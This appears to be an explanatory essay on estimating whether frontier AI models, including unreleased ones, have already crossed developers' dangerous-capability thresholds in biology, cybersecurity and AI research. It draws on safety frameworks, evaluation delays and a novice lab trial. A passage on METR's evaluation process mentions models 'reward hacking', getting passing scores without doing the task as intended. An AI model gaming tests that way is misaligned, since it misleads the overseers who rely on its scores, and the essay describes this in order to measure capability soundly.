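# Nowcasting whether dangerous AI capability thresholds have already been crossed

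## What nowcasting is and why present AI capability must be estimated

Nowcasting means estimating a present or very recent quantity before direct measurements of it are available. The word, a blend of "now" and "forecasting", comes from meteorology. Economists use the technique to estimate current growth, and epidemiologists use it to estimate the size of an outbreak. It could also help estimate whether an existing artificial intelligence (AI) system has already reached a level of ability that its developer or a regulator calls dangerous. Outsiders can learn that a model has reached such a level weeks or months after it happens, and some models are never released outside the company that built them.

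### A nowcast of economic growth

Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, is the standard example. The third quarter of 2026 ended on September 30, but the US government did not publish its first estimate of growth in that quarter until October 29. That estimate was an annual rate of 3.4%, as Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*. On November 25, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the figure, raised the estimate to 4.3% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

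The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, must make decisions before such figures are final. The Atlanta Fed, one of its regional banks, therefore publishes a running estimate called *GDPNow*, starting about 90 days before BEA's first figure for a quarter. The model divides GDP into 13 components. For each one, a "bridge equation" links monthly data that are already out, such as retail trade or home building, to the quarterly figure that BEA will later publish. A statistical forecast fills in any missing months. The model then adds up the components, with no manual adjustment to the result, and repeats the calculation six or seven times a month as new data come in.

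GDPNow's last estimate for the third quarter was 3.3%, a tenth of a point from BEA's first figure and one point below the revised one. EconoTimes' *Atlanta Fed GDPNow Rises to 3.1% for Q4 2026 U.S. Growth* (2026) puts the average gap between the model's final estimates and the latest official rates at 1.4 points over six quarters, with GDPNow too low in five of them. Some of that gap may come from BEA's own revisions, because GDPNow imitates BEA's methods to predict BEA's first figure. The errors are still large for a number that is usually in the low single digits. Economists can tolerate them partly because an official figure always follows and shows how large they were.

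A nowcast estimates something that has happened or is happening but has not been fully measured, whereas a forecast estimates something that has not happened yet. Some estimates are both. GDPNow's December 1, 2026 estimate of 3.1% fourth-quarter growth was partly a forecast, because a month of the quarter remained.

Meteorologists measure present conditions directly, and their nowcasts extend radar and satellite readings over the next two to six hours. Economists and epidemiologists can't measure the present directly, so they have to estimate it. For instance, people fall ill days before their test results reach a health agency, so the latest daily counts are almost always too low. Nowcasting is harder when the present itself must be estimated, as it must be for AI capability.

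### Models, thresholds and crossings

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether such a model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes one demanding type of evaluation. In this type, novices work through a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, with and without access to a model, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

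Developers connect such tests to decisions through safety frameworks, published documents that state which abilities a company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers.

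Developers have already announced that models have reached some of these levels. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched on September 3, 2026, was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026). Two days earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) reporting tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had judged "with some uncertainty" that the model was above its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons but below the higher one.

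Such a verdict can come later than the crossing, which is the first moment when some existing AI system has the ability that a threshold describes, whether or not anyone has noticed. If OpenAI's verdict on Astra was right, the crossing happened by September 3, but it may have happened earlier, while Astra was in development or in a model that another company had not released. The timing matters under OpenAI's framework, which requires safeguards for "Critical" abilities during development, regardless of release plans.

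A little notation separates the two kinds of question. Let *T* be the date of the crossing, and let *D(t)* be the data available on date *t*. Statisticians call *D(t)* a vintage: the data as they stood on that day, before later additions and revisions. The nowcast is then the probability

P(*T* ≤ *t* | *D(t)*),

the chance that the crossing has already happened, given what an analyst can know today. A forecast replaces *T* ≤ *t* with *T* ≤ *t* + *h*, where *h* is some stretch of future time. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* is work of the forecasting kind. It predicts a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of rival models, from its release date, and then predicts scores on harder tests from that rating. A high forecast gives a developer or a government reason to prepare safeguards. A high nowcast means that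 the safeguards may already be overdue.

Two quantities need separate estimates. The public frontier is the highest capability among models that outsiders can use on a given date. The internal frontier is the highest capability among all models that exist on that date, including unreleased ones. The internal frontier is always at least as high as the public frontier because it includes every public model, so an unreleased model can cross a threshold before any public model does. Published research mostly tracks the public frontier. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, compares the models that researchers tested with the best model "publicly or commercially available" on the date of each evaluation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that the capabilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially hard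 to assess.

### The chain of delays

A model acquires its abilities during training. Developers save and test intermediate versions, but a test can only detect an ability the model already has, so even developers find out about it afterwards.

Next, the company often starts using the model internally, and employees may give it programming and research work while formal testing continues. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that appear to have gone through such a period. A threshold concerning AI research may already matter at this stage, because the model can speed up work on its successors. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls internal use "upstream" of public use for this reason, and adds that internal use is not subject to the public scrutiny that often pushes companies to fix visible problems.

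Formal testing adds further delay, and its results depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing budget and further training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so it appears to cross a threshold later than it did. After testing, the developer still has to reach a verdict and write it up.

The release lag, the time between a model's first working version inside a company and its public release, varies a good deal. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, as *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes. Some models may never be released. Of the 20 researchers in that study who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public deployment.

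Independent testers usually can't begin until a model is released or they get special access, and their findings take time to appear. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged on November 5, 2026 that it was "plausible" that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. That judgment came sixteen weeks after the date it concerned. Published findings may also leave out the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions on risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

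Effects in the world, such as a new kind of cyberattack, appear last. They also have a reporting delay, the time between an event and the publication of its record, because a victim has to notice the attack, investigate it and decide to tell someone. The detection delay is the total time from when a threshold is crossed to when analysts judge that the evidence shows the crossing.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of early 2026, is an example of this chain with some known dates. According to its system card, published on April 7, signs of very strong general ability had appeared during training, and Anthropic held a 24-hour review before allowing widespread internal use. The model then proved able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic limited it to a few partners working on cyber defence. The general public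 first got a model of the same class on June 9, when Anthropic launched a successor with added safeguards (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could examine a model of this class |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 24 | Training shows early signs of strong ability | Anthropic's developers |
| February 24 | Internal use begins | Anthropic's staff |
| By April 7 | Outside groups, some of them governmental, run tests | Invited testers |
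| April 7 | System card appears | Selected partners |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 launches | Any customer, with safeguards in place |

The first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, on February 24, came six weeks before the system card and fifteen weeks before general release. Any ability the model had on that date therefore existed for fifteen weeks before most people could test for it. The case also shows that the definition of the public frontier is incomplete. Between April 7 and June 9, selected partners could use a Mythos-class model but ordinary customers could not, so the level of the public frontier depended on whether those partners counted as outsiders. An analyst has to decide who counts as an outsider before making any estimate.

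Faster disclosure would help outsiders, but it would not remove the need for estimation, because even developers can be uncertain about what their models can do. Claude Mythos Preview saturated many of Anthropic's most objective tests, meaning that it scored too high for them to distinguish it from stronger models. Anthropic was left with trends in past performance, which it described as "highly noisy and backward-looking", and the impressions of its staff. It concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than it had held for any earlier model. It also disclosed that, late in its testing, it had found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do.

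METR's researchers reported in November that the research abilities of public models are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who reads system cards closely, agreed with Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that its newest model stays below the higher biological threshold, but doubted that the company's method would catch a sudden jump in advance. A developer can also measure only its own models, whereas a crossing can happen at any company. Full disclosure would make results available sooner, but much would still have to be estimated.

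### Methods with a record, and a use without one

Three families of statistical method suit data of this kind.

Mixed-frequency models combine data series that arrive at different intervals, as GDPNow does with monthly and quarterly figures. For AI, they could combine frequent benchmark scores with rare and expensive dangerous-capability evaluations.

Corrections for reporting delay scale up the latest, incomplete counts based on how long past records took to arrive. Epidemiologists use them to estimate recent infections, and AI analysts could use them to account for unpublished incidents and test results.

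Syndromic surveillance means watching early, indirect signs of a problem instead of waiting for confirmed cases, as a health agency does when it tracks the symptoms patients report in emergency rooms. For AI, a sign might be a sudden rise in attacks that earlier models could not have carried out.

All three have long been used in economics or public health, but only some of the parts exist for AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a method for placing many tests on a single scale by jointly estimating each model's capability and each test's difficulty. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI's fitted trend shows the top score rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. *Frontier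 Lag* uses the index as its main measure of the public frontier, and *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) audits the evidence behind claims of AI progress. An informal nowcast, the online essay *My picture of the present in AI*, includes one observer's guesses about the best internal models, based on judgement instead of a fitted statistical model.

As of early December 2026, no published model appears to combine the three families to estimate whether an AI system has crossed a dangerous threshold. GDPNow's track record can't be assumed to apply to this proposed use, because anyone can check the Atlanta Fed's estimates against the growth rate BEA publishes each quarter, but no agency publishes the date when an AI system crossed a threshold.

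## Turning a written threshold into something that can be estimated

Safety frameworks usually describe a dangerous ability in a sentence or two, which gives a nowcast of AI capability a less exact target than GDPNow's. An analyst must turn that description into a quantity before estimating whether any model has reached it.

Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and use them, if the weapons have serious potential for catastrophic damage. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. The policy does not specify how much help is significant, or what these people would have achieved without the model. An analyst has to settle both points,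 and several others, to estimate whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### From a sentence to a quantity

The estimate has to cover every company's models, because a crossing can happen at any of them. One model can also exist in several forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The safeguards may stop Fable from answering a dangerous question, but they don't remove its ability to answer, so the estimate should describe the model without its safeguards.

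The ability often has several parts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity, which covers a model that automates either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Either ability is enough, so the threshold is crossed as soon as a model has one of them. Anthropic's higher biological threshold instead requires a model to carry a team through every stage of making a novel weapon, from designing the agent to spreading it, so a single missing skill can keep a model below the threshold.

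How much capability can be elicited from a model depends on the user. An expert can spot the model's mistakes and ask a better question, whereas a novice may follow a wrong answer for days. If a threshold concerns novices, the analyst needs to know what novices achieve with the model, even if expert testers can get much more out of it.

Measuring how much a model helps also requires a baseline. OpenAI compares novices who use a model with novices who have the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's baseline for its higher threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, but it gives no year for its lower threshold. A fixed year matters because, if testers compared each new model only with the one before it, every increase in help could look small even after the total increase had become large.

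Finally, each finding needs a date and a model version. METR (2026) published its conclusions about Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, but they were based on September 23 observations of an early snapshot.

For Anthropic's lower threshold, the full question might be whether, by December 5, 2026, any company had a model that, without safeguards, would make science graduates at least twice as likely to produce a catastrophic weapon as similar graduates with only the tools of 2023. The analyst, not Anthropic, chose the factor of two and the 2023 baseline.

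With those choices fixed, let *x(t)* be the latent capability of the most capable model that exists on date *t*. Latent capability is the unobserved ability that a statistical model infers from test scores and other signals. Let *c* be the level that the threshold requires, on the same scale. The crossing is the first date on which capability reaches that level:

*T* = min{ *t* : *x(t)* ≥ *c* }.

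As long as developers keep their best models, *x(t)* never falls. The crossing has then happened by date *t* exactly when *x(t)* is at least *c*, and the nowcast becomes

P(*T* ≤ *t* | *D(t)*) = P(*x(t)* ≥ *c* | *D(t)*).

### Why the threshold level is uncertain

Most work on AI capability concerns *x(t)*, but the threshold *c* is uncertain too. In an invented example, an analyst estimates *x(t)* at 100, with a standard error of 3, and knows that *c* is exactly 103. If the errors follow a normal curve, the probability of a crossing is about 16%. If *c* is itself uncertain, with a standard error of 4, the probability rises to about 27%, because the true threshold may be lower than 103. If *c* is instead known to be exactly 106, the probability is about 2%.

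This uncertainty comes partly from vague words such as "significantly" and partly from the absence of agreed tests. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, so an analyst can't look up a passing score.

In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind identified the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then set each "Critical Capability Level" at the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow them. If its analysts missed an easier path, a model could enable severe harm before reaching the written level.

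Companies also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic replaced its policy on February 24, 2026 and had revised the new one four times by July 8. The revisions of May 26 included a change to the threshold for novel weapons, which Anthropic called a clarification. Anthropic's short name for this threshold is CB-2, and the lower biological threshold is CB-1. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new text requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists.

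Even clarifying a threshold can change a verdict. Two weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and judged it to be below CB-2, but wrote in the same assessment that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That finding might have counted as a crossing under a threshold about helping expert-backed teams. Anyone collecting such verdicts should therefore record the policy version beside each one, and treat each version as having its own *c* and crossing date. Otherwise a change in wording can be mistaken for a change in what models can do.

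### How the companies' wording compares

The table paraphrases Anthropic's thresholds as of July 2026 and the "High" thresholds from the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025. OpenAI was still using that framework's labels in August 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI ("High") |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | CB-1: significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, a catastrophic weapon. CB-2: replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel one | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
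| Cybersecurity | The company reports cyber tests separately from its verdicts on these thresholds | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale operations, by automating attacks or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities |
| AI research | Fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams | Have the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |

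OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological thresholds for novices differ in what the novice must achieve. OpenAI's covers creating a threat. Anthropic's also covers using it and specifies a potential for catastrophic damage, so a model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Anthropic's.

The gap is wider for AI research. A model that worked as well as a good engineering assistant could reach OpenAI's High level and still be far from replacing a research team. Whether AI has crossed the research threshold therefore depends on which company's definition is used, and an analyst who pooled the two companies' verdicts would be combining measurements of different things.

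Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* on April 17, 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on it, divides the risks into misuse, which includes weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and a second group covering machine-learning research and misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The new version added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains, so Google DeepMind's thresholds come in more than one tier, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's do. An analyst must therefore specify which tier a nowcast concerns.

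### Crossed, not ruled out, and not crossed

A developer's tests can support three different verdicts, and each implies something different about the crossing date *T*. News reports and even company statements often confuse the three.

| Verdict | State of the evidence | What an analyst can infer about *T* |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to be crossed | Tests establish that the model has the ability | The crossing happened on or before the test date |
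| Not ruled out | The results fit a model with the ability and a model without it | Neither an earliest nor a latest date |
| Shown not to be crossed | Tests establish that the model lacks the ability | This model had not crossed by the test date, but another might have |

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic launched in May 2025, is a case of "not ruled out". Anthropic ran trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, and tested it on virology problems and on evading DNA-order screening. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help that called for its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, so it applied them. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in a news report reproduced by Longterm Wiki that Anthropic's modelling suggested it "might be possible" for a novice to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

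OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the corresponding safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

This was sensible, since waiting for proof could have meant releasing a dangerous model without protection. But it makes the date of a safeguard a poor guide to when AI crossed a threshold. An analyst who recorded May 2025 as the month AI crossed the novice threshold would be recording the date of a precaution. The same is true of Google's models, because Google DeepMind (2025) applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level. How much margin a developer should leave is a separate question, which depends on the consequences of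 being wrong.

OpenAI's statements on cybersecurity show how a verdict can leave it unclear whether a developer has found a capability or only failed to rule it out. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" its Critical threshold, the level above High. In another statement, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" and said it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Horne's report of Astra's launch in September described the Critical threshold as reached. Only that last wording puts the crossing on or before September 3, and only if it reflects a positive finding. If OpenAI still meant that it could not rule the capability out, the launch date doesn't set a latest possible date for the crossing.

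Anthropic's wording varies in a similar way. It judged that Mythos 5.1 "has" CB-1 capabilities, but it usually says it "treats" a model as having them, a phrase that describes how the company will act more than what it has proved. The table gives the main determinations for recent models.

| Model | Threshold | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, cybersecurity | High, not Critical |
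| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity | "May meet" in August 2026; reached, in Horne's September report |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, CB-1 | Treated as reached |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, CB-2 | Not reached |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, AI research | Not reached |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic, CB-2 | Not reached |

Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5 partly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly in biology, and Opus 5.5 still had several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic nevertheless released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for the Fable models. Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Its predecessor was already above CB-1, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to the general public only as Fable, with biology safeguards, so the remaining uncertainty is mainly about CB-2.

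The CB-2 verdicts are judgments rather than measurements. Anthropic called its verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that most of Anthropic's case rested on exercises run by people, in which the model fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. These weaknesses are relevant but hard to score, and the exercises are hard to repeat often. A nowcast should treat "not reached" here as an expert opinion with an unknown error rate, which makes a crossing less likely but doesn't rule it out.

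Research automation poses the same difficulty. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

### From test scores to laboratory work

Even a precise test score may be weak evidence of real harm. By 2025, models had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but making a virus also takes manual skill, equipment and weeks of work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI help improved novices' performance in a physical laboratory.

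The trial's 153 participants had little laboratory experience. A randomly chosen 77 had access to both AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Between June 26 and August 22, 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. They had to find their own methods and choose their own materials for five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless stand-in, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

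The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no significant benefit from AI, but its main result was compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate.

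Other measures favoured the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% of its members succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the last four tasks, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the team pooled the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate for a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

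That interval can be used to estimate the chance of a crossing at different values of *c*. A rough calculation that treats the logarithm of the ratio as normally distributed gives about an 85% chance that AI helped at all, close to the researchers' own figure. It gives about a 40% chance that AI raised success by at least half, and about a 13% chance that AI at least doubled success. The same data could thus make a crossing look likely or unlikely, depending on how much help counts as significant, and Hong and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on this.

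The trial was too small to settle the matter. Its planners expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks, but far fewer did. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out important parts of a real attack, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified some of the DNA work. A novice could therefore succeed in the trial without being able to make a weapon. Nor would failure in the trial rule out a better-organised novice making one.

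Participants could use Claude Opus 4 without the filters that normally block dangerous answers, so the trial bears on Anthropic's 2025 decision. It suggests that the average benefit to novices was modest, but it is not enough to change the finding from "not ruled out" to "shown not to be crossed". Participants could also switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and two newer models became available during the last weeks, so the result reflects a mix of models, not Claude Opus 4 alone.

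The models of late 2026 may help novices more than the trial found. Models in the trial often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and the researchers point to newer biology systems that make fewer such errors. Users may also have become better at getting help from AI. Other obstacles may persist. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. An analyst can use the trial to estimate *x(t)* for novices in mid-2025, then widen the uncertainty for every month since. The trial has little bearing on CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams with scientific training.

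Repeating the 2025 trial with current models would help, but it would be slow. The trial lasted eight weeks, and its results appeared almost six months after the last session.

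## Collecting evaluation results and dating them

An analyst who dated the novice trial's results by their publication would mistake the abilities of mid-2025 models for those of early-2026 models. A nowcast therefore needs to record separately when an ability existed, when it was discovered, and when the finding was published.

### One row for each result

A workable record has one row for each result, with four dates: when the tested version of the model existed, when testers examined it, when they reported the result, and when anyone revised the result. The row should also give the version of the test, the elicitation method, the computing budget and the source.

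Fabricio Costa, in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, uses an equation to explain why these details matter. In simplified form, it is

*Y* = *h*(*θ*; *p*, *r*, *j*) + *ε*.

Here *Y* is the score and *θ* is the model's latent capability. The score also depends on the prompting and tools (*p*), the computing budget (*r*), the scoring method (*j*) and random error (*ε*). The function *h* differs between tests and between versions of the same test. A score can therefore rise while capability stays the same, for example because testers gave the model better tools.

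The invented record below covers two models and two tests. One test measures a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate (here 50%). The budgets are in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

| Result | Model existed by | Tested | Reported | Revised | Test version | Elicitation | Budget per task | Source |
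|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 5-hour time horizon | Jan 10 | Feb 2–12 | Feb 20 | Mar 3, to 4 hours | Long tasks 1.1 | Tools, tuned prompts | 8 million tokens | Outside tester |
| Model A: 71% | Jan 10 | Unknown | Feb 1 | No | Virology quiz 2.0 | Basic prompt | Not stated | Developer |
| Model B: 78% | Mar 15 | Unknown | Apr 7 | No | Virology quiz 2.0 | Web search | Not stated | Developer |
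| Model B: 9-hour time horizon | Mar 15 | Apr 20–30 | May 8 | No | Long tasks 1.1 | Tools, tuned prompts | 8 million tokens | Outside tester |

The date the model existed is the most useful one for dating a crossing. If the February test had shown that model A had a dangerous ability, the crossing would have happened by January 10, because the tested version already existed then. The elicitation column shows that model B could search the web during the virology quiz and model A could not, so model B's seven-point lead may not reflect greater capability.

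Outsiders often don't know when a version of a model first existed and have to use the earliest date they can find. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, but METR did not publish its measurement of an early version until May 8. Dating the measured ability to May 8 would place it at least ten weeks too late.

The source of a score matters because developers have an interest in making their models look good. Epoch AI checked for exaggeration on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, by comparing published scores with its own runs for eight models from different developers. The largest difference was 2.8 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But the standard errors of its own scores were two to three points, so Epoch AI could have missed a small exaggeration.

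Dangerous-capability tests are harder to check. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs many of them, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* omits the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't repeat those tests.

### Vintages and the ragged edge

The four dates let an analyst reconstruct any vintage of the data. In the invented record, model A has a time horizon of five hours in the February 25 vintage and four hours in the March 10 vintage. The record should keep both values, because anyone who later checks how well a nowcast would have worked in February has to use the five-hour figure. Nobody had the corrected figure yet.

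Revisions can change the apparent pace of progress as well as its level. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method for calculating time horizons, which had included a penalty that made the fitted curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models (METR, 2026). An analyst using the March 2 estimates would therefore have seen somewhat faster growth than one using the March 4 estimates.

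Economists say a dataset has a "ragged edge" when the latest values have arrived for some series but not for others. On April 10, an analyst using the invented record would have model B's quiz score but not its time horizon. Real models also have such gaps. After its May 8, 2026 update, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models that still had no time horizon.

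Some of this delay comes from the evaluation itself, which usually takes METR at least one or two weeks. METR first tries a model on a small set of practice tasks to choose suitable tools and settings, then runs it six times on each task in a larger set. Reviewers check the results for "reward hacks", in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. METR also has limited capacity and skips some models, so it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

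When a model has no result on a test, it is better to estimate the score from its results on other tests, with a wider margin of error, than to drop the model or copy the previous model's score. A capability index can be used to make this estimate. Dropping every model with a missing result would remove many of the newest ones, and copying the previous model's score would assume that no progress had occurred.

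### Academic tests of older models

Academic papers contain thousands of test results, but many are for models that others had already overtaken. David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor measured how far behind these models were in *Frontier Lag*, posted in May 2026 and revised in September. They searched OpenAlex, a database of research literature, for language-model papers published between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 112,303 records. An AI model then read the titles and abstracts and identified 18,574 papers that tested named models on applied work, such as medicine, law or coding.

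For 12,668 of these papers, the researchers could compare the main model tested, usually the strongest in the paper, with the best model publicly available at the time of the test. In the median paper, the main model was 10.45 points behind the best one on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or roughly nine months of progress at the index's recent pace of about 14 points a year. The gap grew by about four points a year. Among papers published in early 2026, the most common main model was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in 2024.

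The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed test dates. Of the 4,757 papers whose full text the researchers could search, only 877 (18.4%) gave a test date. For papers without one, they generally assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap rose to 14.84 points when they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 when they assumed a year.

In the 746 papers that gave a test date and could be scored without this assumption, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months of progress. These papers may not be typical, since 28% of medical papers gave a test date but only 5% of coding papers did. The audit is convincing evidence that academic tests trail the public frontier, but the lag could be from a few months to about a year.

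Relying on these papers alone would make the public frontier look too low. They can still help an analyst estimate how difficult a test is, as long as each row names the model and its settings. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the papers' abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested. Even in the full texts, only 21.2% of papers on models with a reasoning mode specified whether it was on.

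### What the public record leaves out

A record can contain many results but too few that an analyst can connect. Costa tried to forecast AI milestones from public data, found that the data could not support the analysis, and audited them instead. The audit covers evidence available up to August 12, 2026 on 62 systems. Of these, 35 are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and 27 are closed.

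Forecasters often predict a model's capability from its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. Costa found a compute estimate for 43 systems and a METR time horizon for 26, but only seven systems had both.

| Type of system | Number | With a compute estimate | With a METR time horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

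Every closed model from 2026 in the sample lacked a compute estimate, so the relationship was hardest to check for the newest commercial models. An analyst who fitted a line to the seven complete cases and extended it to those models would be assuming that the relationship did not depend on what companies chose to disclose.

The results also came from few sources. Of the 71 quantitative findings Costa counted, most of them benchmark results, 52 came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme. By a standard measure, the findings were as concentrated as if they had come from 1.85 sources of equal size. Any flaw in METR's tasks or scoring could affect all 52 results, so a nowcast that treated them as independent would be far too confident.

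Costa chose the systems partly for their importance and partly for the records they had, so these percentages don't describe AI testing as a whole. Developers may also hold much fuller records of their own models. But the audit does describe the kind of public evidence an outside analyst would have to work with.

### Joining two versions of a test

Results in a series can stop being comparable when testers change the test. METR (2026) replaced Time Horizon 1.0 with version 1.1 in January 2026, expanding its tasks from 170 to 228 and moving to different testing software. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some would have needed major changes to the software that connects a model to its tools. The table shows the results for five models, in minutes.

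| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

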